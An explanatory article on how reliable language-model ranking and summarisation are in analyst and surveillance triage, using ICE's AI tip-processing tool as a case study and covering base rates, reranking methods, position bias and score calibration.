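# Reliability of Language-Model Summaries and Rankings in Analyst and Surveillance Review

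## Where summaries and rankings enter review work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help organisations get through more written material than their staff can read. Intelligence agencies, police tip lines, bank compliance departments and law firms use them especially to rank and summarise items. In ranking, the model gives each item a score or a category, and people review the highest-ranked items first. In summarising, the model condenses an item into a few sentences, which a person reads before the item or instead of it. Both happen near the start of a process that can end in an investigation, an arrest or a frozen account, and the person who takes that last step may never see the original item.

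A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it produces a passage by repeating that prediction. This training makes its output read like competent human prose, and false sentences can read as well as true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess, like students facing a hard exam, because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. However, according to the literature review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Readers of a finished summary don't see those estimates unless the system is built to display them.

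What reviewers look for depends on the setting. Banks run software that flags unusual transactions, and compliance staff decide which ones to report to the authorities. In litigation, reviewers search a company's documents for those relevant to the case. Analysts in a security operations centre review alerts from programs that monitor a network for intruders. The work of intelligence agencies is the hardest to observe from outside. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster". Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* quotes a 2024 statement in which the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 listed summarisation among their uses of AI. Beyond remarks like these, the campaign group had to rely on leaks, procurement requests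 and policy documents.

All these settings involve triage, the sorting of incoming items by how soon, or whether, a person will look at them. A flag is a machine's mark that an item may deserve attention, and proves nothing by itself. A finding is a statement that a named person has checked against the source material and stands behind. The two can look identical on a screen. "Subject is selling forged passports" could be a model's summary of an anonymous web form or the conclusion of an officer who spent a week on the case.

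### ICE's tip line

One deployment can be followed in detail through public records. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs a tip line where members of the public and police officers report suspected crimes and immigration violations. ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice in the US government's official gazette, puts the number of people filling in the form at 515,358. At an estimated 11 minutes each, they spend a total of 94,482 hours on it.

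Since 2 May 2025, ICE has used language models to process the tips it receives through the web. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists the tool in its 2025 inventory of AI uses as *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, and gives its purpose as reducing the "time-consuming manual effort required to review and categorize incoming tips". The tool adds a short summary and a recommended case category to each tip. DHS calls the summary a BLUF, for "bottom line up front", a military term for putting the conclusion first. The category must come from a fixed list belonging to Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's investigative arm. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the tool, which uses commercial models with no further training on the agency's data.

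The tool is one of many at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports 238 AI uses in the department's inventory, 86 of them in law enforcement. ICE accounts for 51 of the 238, nearly double its number a year earlier.

### From tip to decision

A tip starts as an allegation by someone ICE may know nothing about. A specialist who takes a tip by telephone can ask callers how they know what they claim, but whoever opens a web tip has only what the tipster chose to type into the form. DHS acknowledged the underlying weakness long before it used language models. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Tipline* (2012), written for an earlier version of the system, lists the risk that a tip is wrong because it comes from a third party rather than the person it concerns.

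Next, the model takes the text of the tip and the list of categories and recommends one category. The fixed list keeps it from inventing a category, but it can still choose the wrong one. DHS expects the recommendations to help the tip line team find and act on urgent tips sooner, so recommending an urgent category in effect flags the tip. Systems elsewhere often give each item a relevance score, which rates how well it matches what someone is looking for, and order the whole collection by that score. Either way, the next person loses sight of the items ranked or sorted lowest. Those tips wait, and nothing on the specialist's screen shows which of them the model misplaced.

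The same model also condenses the tip into the BLUF. Depending on the tip, the summary can leave out a date, a doubt, or a remark that the writer heard the story second-hand or has quarrelled with the person named. It can also add something that was not in the tip. The BLUF is always in English, even when the tip is not. Analysts can click a button to see the tip's full account of the violation in English, but someone who neither reads the original language nor clicks the button has only the model's sentence to go on.

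DHS says the BLUF gives analysts a high-level understanding of a tip "before they review its details". Analysts are therefore meant to read the summary first and then the tip, but nothing in the inventory entry indicates that the software requires them to review the tip at all. According to ICE, the intelligence research specialists who handle tips query departmental, law-enforcement and immigration databases, analyse the results and write an investigative report. Checking the original tip against those databases can turn a flag into a finding, but a specialist who starts from a confidently worded summary may end up looking for what it led them to expect. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it.

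The next step is forwarding, which means passing a flag or summary to someone who will decide or act on it. The specialist refers the lead to whichever DHS office covers the place and the type of allegation. Under the 2012 procedure, a supervisor first decided whether the tip was "actionable". Tips that were not went into a search system where other investigators could find them later, with no further work on whether they were true. ICE's 2025 notice does not mention the supervisor, so it is unclear whether that check still exists. The receiving office gets a colleague's report and cannot tell the model's wording from the specialist's unless someone has labelled it.

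Finally, someone in the receiving office decides whether to open an investigation or take other enforcement action. That person is the furthest from the original tip, though such distance is not new in this kind of work. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation because they cannot be in the room where a foreign government deliberates. But a minister who relies on an intelligence service knows that the service exists, while an officer acting on a lead may not know that a model chose which tip to put first and wrote the sentence a colleague began from.

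DHS's main safeguard at this end of the process is a 2012 assurance that staff always investigate and verify a tip before using it as the basis for action against anyone. That assurance predates the model by more than twelve years. ICE's notice dates from December 2025, seven months after the model went into service, and describes the whole sequence from web form to enforcement without mentioning the model. The notice exists to get approval for collecting the information, so perhaps it was never the place for a full description of the software. Still, someone who relied on it would conclude that only people read the tips.

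### Why the tool counts as "not high-impact"

The inventory labels the tip tool "Not high-impact". White House rules on federal AI classify AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects certain interests. The law firm Wiley's alert on the rules, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, lists civil rights, civil liberties and privacy first among these interests.

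AI uses classed as high-impact must meet risk-management requirements that other uses don't. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to a minimum standard or end them. For Mobile Fortify, a facial-recognition app that ICE does class as high-impact, the outstanding work included an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and a way for people to appeal.

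DHS sorts its AI uses into three classes. FedScoop counts 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The last class exists because White House rules treat certain uses, including some in law enforcement, as high-impact until an official decides otherwise. According to the *Glossary* of an independent site that republishes the inventory, the department's chief AI officer reviews such a use and supplies a justification for removing it from the high-impact class. The tip tool's entry has the topic label "Law Enforcement", yet DHS put the tool in the plain "Not high-impact" class, and the entry gives no reason. Perhaps the presumption does not extend to sorting tips.

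For most of the 46 uses that it did exempt, DHS argued that the technology only supports a decision and is not its principal basis. It may have thought the same about tips, and reasonably so, since a specialist researches the tip and a separate office investigates before anyone knocks on a door. But this argument covers only the end of the process, and the model acts near the beginning. A tip that the model puts in the wrong category may wait until it is too late to matter, and in that case no one makes a decision about it for which the output could be the "principal basis". When a tip does go forward, each person who handles it can truthfully say that the previous step was only support. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the test was "a pretty high definitional bar".

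### Why most flags are false when the thing sought is rare

A flag's value depends on how often the system is right, and three measures describe this. Recall is the share of relevant items that the system flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. The base rate is the share of all items in the collection that are relevant. People often mistake a recall figure for precision, but the two can differ greatly when the base rate is low.

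If 100 items in a collection of 100,000 are relevant, a base rate of one in a thousand, a system with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 items, it adds 999 false positives.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%, which means about eleven of every twelve flags are false. Yet the system has treated 98,991 of the 100,000 items correctly, and its maker could honestly advertise it as 99% accurate. A system that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure when relevant items are this rare. Precision is low because there are 999 irrelevant items for every relevant one, and even a 1% error rate on the irrelevant items produces far more false flags than true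 ones.

Nothing about the system has to change for precision to change. Here is the same system, with the same 90% recall and the same 1% rate of false flags, on collections with more or fewer relevant items:

| Relevant items in 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

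A vendor that tested the system on 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant items would get 900 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. A buyer who ran the same system on the imagined collection would get 8%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because relevant items make up half of the vendor's test set but a much smaller share of the collection.

Better recall would barely improve precision. A system that caught all 100 relevant items but still flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of 9%. Reducing false flags matters more. For half of all flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant item in 1,100.

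The system is still useful. A randomly chosen item has a 0.1% chance of being relevant, while a flagged item has an 8% chance. At five minutes per item, reading the whole collection would take a person about 8,300 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. Reading only the flagged items would take 91 hours and find 90 of the 100 relevant ones. That saves a great deal of work, as long as someone reads the flagged items. If they are passed on unread, they include 999 false leads along with the 90 true ones, and 10 relevant items remain among the 98,911 unflagged items that nobody plans to read.

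ICE's inventory entry includes none of the three numbers needed for this calculation, so nobody can use the entry to do it for the tip line. The base rate among tips may well be higher than one in a thousand, since people who file tips have already chosen what to report.

The CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation, illustrates how a flood of reports affects the people who receive it. Stanford's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. It found that officers were overwhelmed by the volume, though many of those interviewed also called the process enormously valuable. More recently, officers told a New Mexico court that most alerts from Meta's platforms were useless to them, often because essential evidence was missing, according to Digital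 Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. This complaint is not quite about precision, because an alert without evidence can concern a real crime and still take up an officer's time just as a false one does.

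## How language models rank a large collection

A language model could read all 100,000 items of the imagined collection, but most search systems give it only some of them. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), an early study of chatbots as rankers, describes the usual design. A fast search that uses little computation picks out candidates, and a slower model then puts them in a better order. Specialists call the slower step reranking.

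### What the first stage drops

Many experiments use BM25 for the first stage. This formula scores an item by how often the words of the query occur in it, with extra weight for rare words. It needs no language model and runs quickly over millions of passages, but it depends on shared wording, so a search for "forged passport" will rank a tip low if the writer says only that a neighbour "sorts out papers for people". Other first-stage systems, such as SPLADE++, use small neural networks to match related words as well as identical ones.

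Suppose the first stage keeps 1,000 of the 100,000 items, including 80 of the 100 relevant ones. The language model reranks only these 1,000. Even a perfect reordering can only bring the 80 to the top, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed 80%. The other 20 relevant items are not scored or ranked, so an analyst who reads the entire list still won't find them. Finding them would take a separate check of the discarded items.

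The first stage, which selects the candidates to rank, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) compared models that recommend products in conversation. Ranking scores rose by 57% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 89% for GPT-5.2 when the models could draw on the full catalogue instead of 250 preselected candidates. In *Found in the Middle* (2023), Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing BM25 with SPLADE++ raised scores by an average of 7.26 points on a 100-point scale.

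That scale is nDCG@10, the usual measure of ranking quality. It gives credit for each relevant item in the first ten places and divides the total by the highest total possible under any ordering. An item gets full credit in first place, 63% in second and 29% in tenth. The measure suits web search, where few people look past the first page, but it ignores most of the items an analyst will read in a list of 50.

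### Scoring, comparing and sorting

Pointwise ranking is the simplest way to reorder the candidates. The model reads one item at a time and answers whether it matches the query. The software then scores the item using the probability the model gave its answer. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, in which a "Yes" scores 1 plus its probability and a "No" scores 1 minus its probability, so a confident yes scores near 2 and a confident no near 0. Ranking 100 items takes 100 calls to the model, which can all run at once, and no item's score depends on any other item.

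The scores have to be comparable, though. If a long police report gets 1.8 and a short web form gets 1.7, the report ranks higher, even if the gap reflects only length or style. Some commercial services also withhold the probabilities. The model can write out a grade instead, say from 0 to 3, but then many items tie.

In pairwise ranking, the model chooses the better match from two items at a time. A hundred items make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Qin and colleagues gave the model every pair twice, swapping the order of the items, because its answer can depend on which one comes first in the prompt. That takes 9,900 calls. An item gets one point if it wins both times, and each gets half a point if the two answers conflict. An open model with 20 billion parameters scored 72.4 with this method on a standard set of 43 web queries, compared with 64.6 when it judged items one at a time.

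Some versions of pairwise ranking reduce the number of comparisons by skipping most of the pairs. A sorting algorithm can infer that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C, although a language model's answers are not always consistent in this way. Another version starts at the bottom of the list and compares neighbours, swapping them when the lower one wins. For a list of 100 items, one pass takes 99 comparisons and can move an item from the bottom to the top. Ten passes, or at most 990 comparisons, are enough to find the top ten.

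In listwise ranking, the model receives a numbered batch of items and writes the numbers in order of relevance, such as "2 > 3 > 1". It can compare the items with one another, and one call orders the whole batch. But it can also leave items out, repeat them or refuse the task. The software then typically uses the first-stage order for any missing items.

The chatbots of 2023 could not take in 100 passages at once, so *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* used a sliding window. The model orders the bottom 20 passages, the window moves up 10 places, and the model orders the 20 passages now in the window. This repeats until the window reaches the top of the list, which takes nine calls for 100 passages.

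| | Items per call | Calls for 100 items | Calls for 1,000 | Calls for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Pairwise, one order | 2 | 4,950 | 499,500 | about 5 billion |
| Pairwise, both orders | 2 | 9,900 | 999,000 | about 10 billion |
| Listwise, window of 20 moved by 10 | 20 | 9 | 99 | 9,999 |

Listwise ranking processes more text than the number of calls suggests. Nine windows of 20 contain 180 items' worth of text, compared with 100 for pointwise ranking, because most items appear in two windows. Comparing every pair in both orders means processing 19,800 items' worth, which makes pairwise ranking of a whole collection impractical. Pointwise and listwise ranking process far less, but still enough that they are usually run only after a first stage has narrowed the collection.

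### How an item climbs through the windows

A relevant tip that the first stage put in 95th place starts in the first window, which covers places 81 to 100. If the model ranks it in the top ten of those 20, it moves to a place between 81 and 90, and the next window, which covers places 71 to 90, includes it again. The tip has to finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the last one, which covers places 1 to 20 and decides its final rank. If it comes twelfth in the window that covers places 61 to 80, it stays at place 72, and no later window includes it.

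Even small error rates add up over eight windows. If a relevant item has a 95% chance of staying in the top half each time, and the chances are independent, it reaches the last window only 66% of the time. An item that started in 15th place has to get through one window first, so its chance is 95%. The first stage therefore affects the result both by selecting the candidates and by setting how many windows each must get through.

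Each window can move at most ten items up the list, so a single pass guarantees only the top ten, even if the model makes no mistakes. In the worst case, the best 50 items all start in the bottom half of the list, and one flawless pass brings ten of them to the top and leaves the other 40 below 50th place. Further passes would help, but the gains were small in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, where a second pass with GPT-3.5 raised nDCG@10 from 65.8 to 66.6 and a third raised it to 67.0, while the quality of the first result fell.

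Newer models can read the whole list at once. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) ranked pools of 100 candidates in 50 calls, without small windows. Candidates no longer had to move up the list through successive windows, but their order in the prompt still affected the quality of the ranking.

### The same items in a different order

A prompt has to list a collection's items in an arbitrary order, which can affect the ranking even though it shouldn't. When shuffling the same items changes the ranking, researchers call it permutation inconsistency. A related problem is position bias, a tendency for models to rank items in certain places in the prompt higher or lower than they deserve.

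Both problems come partly from the way language models process text. A typical model works from left to right, so its internal representation of the tenth item can depend on the nine before it. It also tracks how far apart words are, and moving an item changes its distance from the query. Training can add to the bias. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that relevant passages usually appear near the top of the lists used to train rankers, so a model can learn to favour early positions.

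No position in the prompt is reliable for every model. Qiao and colleagues found that relevant passages near the end tended to be at a disadvantage. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 most often reversed pairs of passages in the middle of the list, while GPT-4 did so most often near the end. With a small Llama model, items at the start reached the top least often.

The order of the candidates had a large effect on early chatbots. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, GPT-3.5 scored 65.8 when the candidates were in BM25's order but 25.2 when they were in random order, about half of what BM25 scored on its own. Only part of that drop was position bias, because shuffling also meant that many relevant items had to move up through more windows, and it made the fallback order useless.

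Some recent models are much less sensitive to the order of the candidates. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested commercial models that receive the candidates as options in a multiple-choice question. On a collection of scientific claims, Gemini Decision 1 scored 80.0 with the candidates in first-stage order and 80.3 after a shuffle, a difference well within the margin of error. Perplexity's version 1.2 fell from 78.7 to 65.7, below BM25's 67.9, while its version 1.3 lost only 4.9 points. A buyer therefore can't assume that a given product is free of order dependence.

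Results that are stable on average can still change a lot for single items. *Glance* (2026) tested 100 queries with 20 candidates each and found that the top passage stayed the same in 91% of cases when the order of the candidates changed. The typical passage's estimated probability of relevance barely moved, but one passage's shifted by 0.36. A shift that large hardly matters in a web search, but it may determine whether anyone reads the only tip about a particular crime.

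### A better top five with less stable rankings

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, September 2026) is the most detailed study of this instability. It tested three open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on recommendations of films (MovieLens-32M) and books (Amazon Books). Each model ranked the same candidates 20 times, with the input order shuffled each time. The rankings came from the models' probabilities rather than from generated text, so a given input order always produced the same ranking and any change came from the shuffle.

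They used three measures:

- Pairwise preference instability looks at two items and asks how much the chance that one outranks the other depends on whether each stood near the head, middle or tail of the prompt. It runs from 0, where position makes no difference, to 1, where it can reverse the result completely.
- Global preference inconsistency finds the single ranking that best fits all 20 results and measures how much of the pairwise evidence contradicts it. Coin flips would give about 0.5.
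- Listwise output consistency is the average agreement between two of the 20 rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The study also tested three remedies. Bootstrapping combines the rankings from three shuffles of the list. SGS picks the best item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. STELLA measures the model's position bias on practice lists, then uses it to correct later rankings. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and dataset, with 25 candidates per list.

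| Method | Calls per list | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Bootstrapping | 3 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.72–0.80 |
| SGS | 25 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.76–0.83 |
| STELLA | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.83–0.89 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.06–0.12 |

A list of 25 items contains 300 pairs. An output consistency of 0.58 means that the rankings from two shuffles put about 63 of those pairs in opposite orders, and 0.70 means about 45.

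STELLA had the highest hit rate, the share of lists with a relevant item in the top five, in all six combinations. With Mistral on films, the hit rate rose from 48% to 55%, but output consistency fell from 0.63 to 0.06, so two shuffles of the same films produced almost unrelated rankings. STELLA also evened out the average advantage of each place in the prompt, at least in the film test with Llama, where the researchers checked this. But a random ranker would also have no position bias, and its rankings would be just as unstable.

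STELLA may be unstable because it updates its estimates after each call using only the position of the top-ranked item, which provides little information about the order of the other 24. The researchers had also adapted it from a method with a different purpose. The models were small by 2026 standards, and predicting people's taste in films differs from judging the relevance of a police tip, so the numbers may not apply to a large model that reads documents. Still, the study shows that a vendor's figure for top-ranked relevance does not measure whether the same search would return the same list twice.

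### What the remedies gain

The most direct remedy is to average over several shuffles. Tang and colleagues gave each list to the model in 20 random orders, then looked for the central ranking, which disagrees with the 20 results on the fewest pairs. If three shuffles give A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C, the central ranking is A-B-C, because A ranks above B in two of them, A above C in all three, and B above C in two. On passage ranking, this raised scores by an average of 2% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for GPT-4. The best case was GPT-4 with 20 candidates from SPLADE++, which went from 72.0 to 78.5 on one set of queries.

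Twenty shuffles require twenty times as many calls as one, but five gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Averaging across shuffles cancels errors that depend on the order of the items. If the model misjudges an item in every position because it is written in slang or a language the model handles badly, more shuffles will only repeat the error.

CapCal tries to get the same benefit from one extra call. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, send the model the usual prompt but replace the text of every passage with a blank or a placeholder. With nothing to compare, an unbiased model would give each of 20 places a 5% chance of coming first. If the first place gets 15%, the extra 10 points are bias. The method subtracts that excess from the model's real probabilities:

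corrected score = real probability − α × (probability with empty passages − 1/number of candidates)

Suppose the first position gets 30% with the real prompt and 15% with the empty prompt, while the twelfth gets 25% and 3%. With α at 1, the first falls to 20% and the twelfth rises to 27%, so the twelfth now leads. α increases as the model becomes less certain, on the theory that position affects an uncertain model's output more.

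CapCal helped the smallest model most. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters gained about 5 points on general web search and 6 on specialist collections, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 and 2.1. The paper's summary reports gains of more than 10 points, but in its main comparison scores rose that much on only one of the ten collections, a set of debating arguments. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

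DebiasFirst, from Qiao and colleagues, changes the training instead. The researchers ran an existing ranker on 30,000 shuffled lists and counted how often a passage in each input position ended up in each output position. An unbiased ranker would move passages from each input position to every output position equally often. Training then gives less weight to movements the ranker makes too often and more weight to those it makes too rarely, a statistical technique called inverse-propensity weighting. The researchers also rotated the training passages so that each one appeared in many positions.

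DebiasFirst averaged 52.0 points over ten collections when the candidates were shuffled, against 49.8 for the ranker it built on. With candidates in first-stage order, the averages were 52.4 and 51.6. A competing ranker did slightly better when the relevant passage was already in one of the first three places, probably because favouring early places helps when the first stage has ranked well. The researchers tested only windows of 20.

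All these gains are in ranking quality. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the remedies also make the selected items more stable. The team, from the legal-information company Thomson Reuters, used 18 collections, two of them legal. Their main model had 4 billion parameters and read 20 passages per prompt, giving each its own score. The software kept every passage that scored above a fixed cut-off. The researchers then shuffled the candidates, ran the model again and measured the overlap, which is the number of passages kept in both runs divided by the number kept in at least one.

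| Scorer | nDCG@10 | Overlap after a shuffle | Shared items if each run keeps 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0 | 0.44 | 31 |
| Untrained, with CapCal | 37.2 | 0.43 | 30 |
| Untrained, averaged over ten orders | 46.5 | 0.71 | 41 |
| Ordinary training | 44.9 | 0.66 | 40 |
| DebiasFirst, adapted | 45.4 | 0.76 | 43 |
| Order-consistency training | 45.9 | 0.84 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.71 | 41 |

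The last column illustrates the overlap for a list of 50, though the number of items above a fixed cut-off varies. CapCal made no measurable difference to quality or stability in this set-up. Averaging helped a great deal but took ten times as much computation. Order-consistency training, the team's own method, shows the model the same candidates in two orders during training and penalises it when an item's two scores differ. The resulting model's ranking quality was within a point of the other trained versions, but it kept noticeably more of the same items. GPT-5.4 had the best ranking quality in the table but was less stable than four of the smaller models the team trained.

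Changing a model's design can also remove order dependence. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) changed a model so that no candidate can influence another's score and every candidate has the same apparent distance from the query. Agreement on the top five across shuffles was at least 0.98, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 for untrained models. However, nDCG@10 was about 2 to 5 points lower than with ordinary training, and the model could no longer compare items with one another.

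This is close to pointwise ranking, which does not have the problem. Pointwise ranking's reputation for lower quality may also be out of date. Frohmann and colleagues trained a model to score passages one at a time, and it reached 46.6, which was not statistically different from the 45.9 of their best shared-prompt model. The shared-prompt model was 45% faster per query, which is an advantage on a large collection, and it was more accurate on questions whose answers were spread over several documents.

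### Reading the top 50

The order of the top 50 matters little to an analyst who reads them all. If a shuffle moves a tip from 8th place to 31st, the analyst reads it an hour later. Most of the pairs that changed order in the film and book experiments would be harmless to such an analyst, so rank agreement over a whole list overstates the practical problem. The order does matter if the analyst runs out of time, or if only the first few items move to the next stage. In a test by Frohmann and colleagues, a second language model answered questions from the five highest-ranked passages. Shuffling the candidates changed its answer 22% of the time with the untrained ranker and 9% of the time with GPT-5.4.

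At the cut-off, a difference of one place decides whether anyone reads an item. With an overlap of 0.71, two runs that each keep 50 items share about 41 and differ in the other nine. The average quality of the two lists may be the same, because the items that drop out are often about as good as those that replace them. That would satisfy someone who wants any 50 good leads, but it is much less satisfactory when each item concerns a different person or crime, since one good lead does not replace another.

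A vague or badly written tip about a serious crime may rank near the cut-off precisely because the model finds it hard to judge, and then the shuffle determines whether it makes the top 50. This matters less for items the model has judged correctly, since those near the line are the weakest of the 50 and any cut-off has to exclude something. An agency or a law firm may also have to explain why it did not read a document, and "the model ranked it 53rd" is a poor answer when another order would have put it 47th.

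Always using the same input order would hide the problem without solving it. The list would look stable, but each item's rank would still depend on its neighbours, which change in a live queue whenever new items arrive. The order from the first stage is also not always the best one. Even a fixed order does not guarantee identical results. Frohmann and colleagues found that rescoring identical text in a separate batch did not return exactly the same number.

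A team can measure instability without knowing which items are relevant by running the same candidates through the model in several orders and checking which items move across the selection cutoff. Five runs of the sliding window over 100 candidates take 45 calls instead of nine. In the example with an overlap of 0.71, a reviewer who read everything selected by either of two runs would read 59 items instead of 50.

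## What a relevance score does and does not show

A reviewer can stop reading a ranked list after a fixed number of items, such as 50, or at a fixed score, such as 0.8. In many systems, a score of 0.8 does not mean that the item has an 80% chance of being relevant, and a reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether it does. A fixed score can therefore seem like a more principled stopping point than it is.

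### Order, score and probability

A ranking gives reviewers only an order in which to read the items. Scores also suggest how far apart the items are, so 0.9 and 0.8 look close together and 0.3 looks far behind. If the scores are probabilities, people can check them by counting how many items at each score prove relevant. About 80% of the items scored 0.8 should be relevant, and about 30% of those scored 0.3. Scores that pass this check at every level are calibrated.

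A good ranking can have badly calibrated scores. Squaring the three scores above gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.09, which keeps the order but changes every implied probability. Measures such as nDCG@10 depend only on the order, so they are the same for both sets. Calibrated scores can also be useless for ranking. A system that gave all 100,000 items in the imagined collection a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them are relevant, but its scores would not help anyone decide what to read.

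A team with calibrated scores could add them up to estimate how many relevant items a batch contains. For example, 1,000 items with an average score of 0.08 should include about 80 relevant ones. The team could also set a threshold by comparing the harm of missing a relevant item with that of reading an irrelevant one. If missing a relevant item is 50 times as bad, the team should read everything with a probability of relevance above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

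Raw scores come in several forms. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests several families of rerankers, including monoT5 and RankLLaMA. The monoT5 score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the model is to answer "true" rather than "false". The RankLLaMA score can be any number. Only the monoT5 score resembles a probability, and it is the probability of the model's answer, not of the item being relevant. To learn what share of items in a score range are relevant, people have to read a sample from that range and count the relevant ones. If they read 200 items scored around 0.8 and find 160 relevant, the true share is probably between 74% and 86%.

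### Thresholds on uncalibrated scores

Suppose the system from the first section flags the 1,089 items in the imagined collection that score at least 0.8, and their average score is 0.9. A supervisor who treats the scores as probabilities will expect about 980 relevant items, but only 90 are relevant. The threshold may still be a sensible way to choose what to read. But skipping the human check for anything above 0.9, or writing "90% match" in a report, does harm.

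Like precision, calibration depends on the base rate, so scores that are calibrated on one collection can be far off on another. In a test set where half the items are relevant, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that relevant items get this score four times as often as irrelevant ones. In the imagined collection, which has 999 irrelevant items for every relevant one, the same score implies that an item has a 4 in 1,003 chance of being relevant, or 0.4%.

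Some models have about the same high confidence when they are wrong as when they are right. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with human assessors from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The models judged whether short passages were relevant to web queries. When they gave yes-or-no answers, their average confidence was above 95% for both correct and incorrect answers, but they matched the human label on only 54% to 75% of passages. In a version of the test with four grades, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly marked a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore do little to separate correct flags from incorrect ones.

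The models also compared passages in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs, and in about three-quarters of those cases their confidence was above 95% both times. When a model picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Agreement between the two answers was a better guide to reliability than the model's confidence, at least for these models and this prompt. The earlier findings on multiple-choice questions suggest that larger models may do better.

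A team can choose a threshold by testing different values on items that people have already judged. Meng and colleagues chose thresholds using one year's TREC data and applied them to another year's. Rank1, a family of rerankers that write out their reasoning before answering, was much less sensitive to the choice of threshold than the others. Thresholds worked particularly well when a model's scores clustered near the two extremes, since few items then fell close to the threshold. But such scores can still be poorly calibrated, because a model can be wrong about many of the items it scores at 0.99.

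### Agreement with human assessors

The figures most favourable to models come from tests that compare search systems. Meng and colleagues tested UMBRELA, a method that prompts GPT-4o to judge relevance, on five years of TREC data. They ranked each year's 35 to 63 search systems on a common measure of search quality, once using human judgements and once using the model's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Even at 0.85, the rankings disagree about which system is better for only about 8% of pairs.

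Agreement on single passages was much lower, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.50. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges each mark 20% of passages relevant, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 84%. People also disagree with one another about relevance, so we should not expect a model to reach 1.

The two results are compatible because errors on single passages can cancel out. A judge who is too generous to every search system will still put the systems in the right order. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in five language models, which marked far more passages relevant than people did but favoured no particular system. The paper also tested treating every passage without a human judgement as irrelevant.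 Agreement on single passages was worse than chance, yet the correlation between system rankings reached 0.70 on some measures. A high correlation may reassure someone choosing between search engines, but an analyst needs the judgement on each tip to be right.

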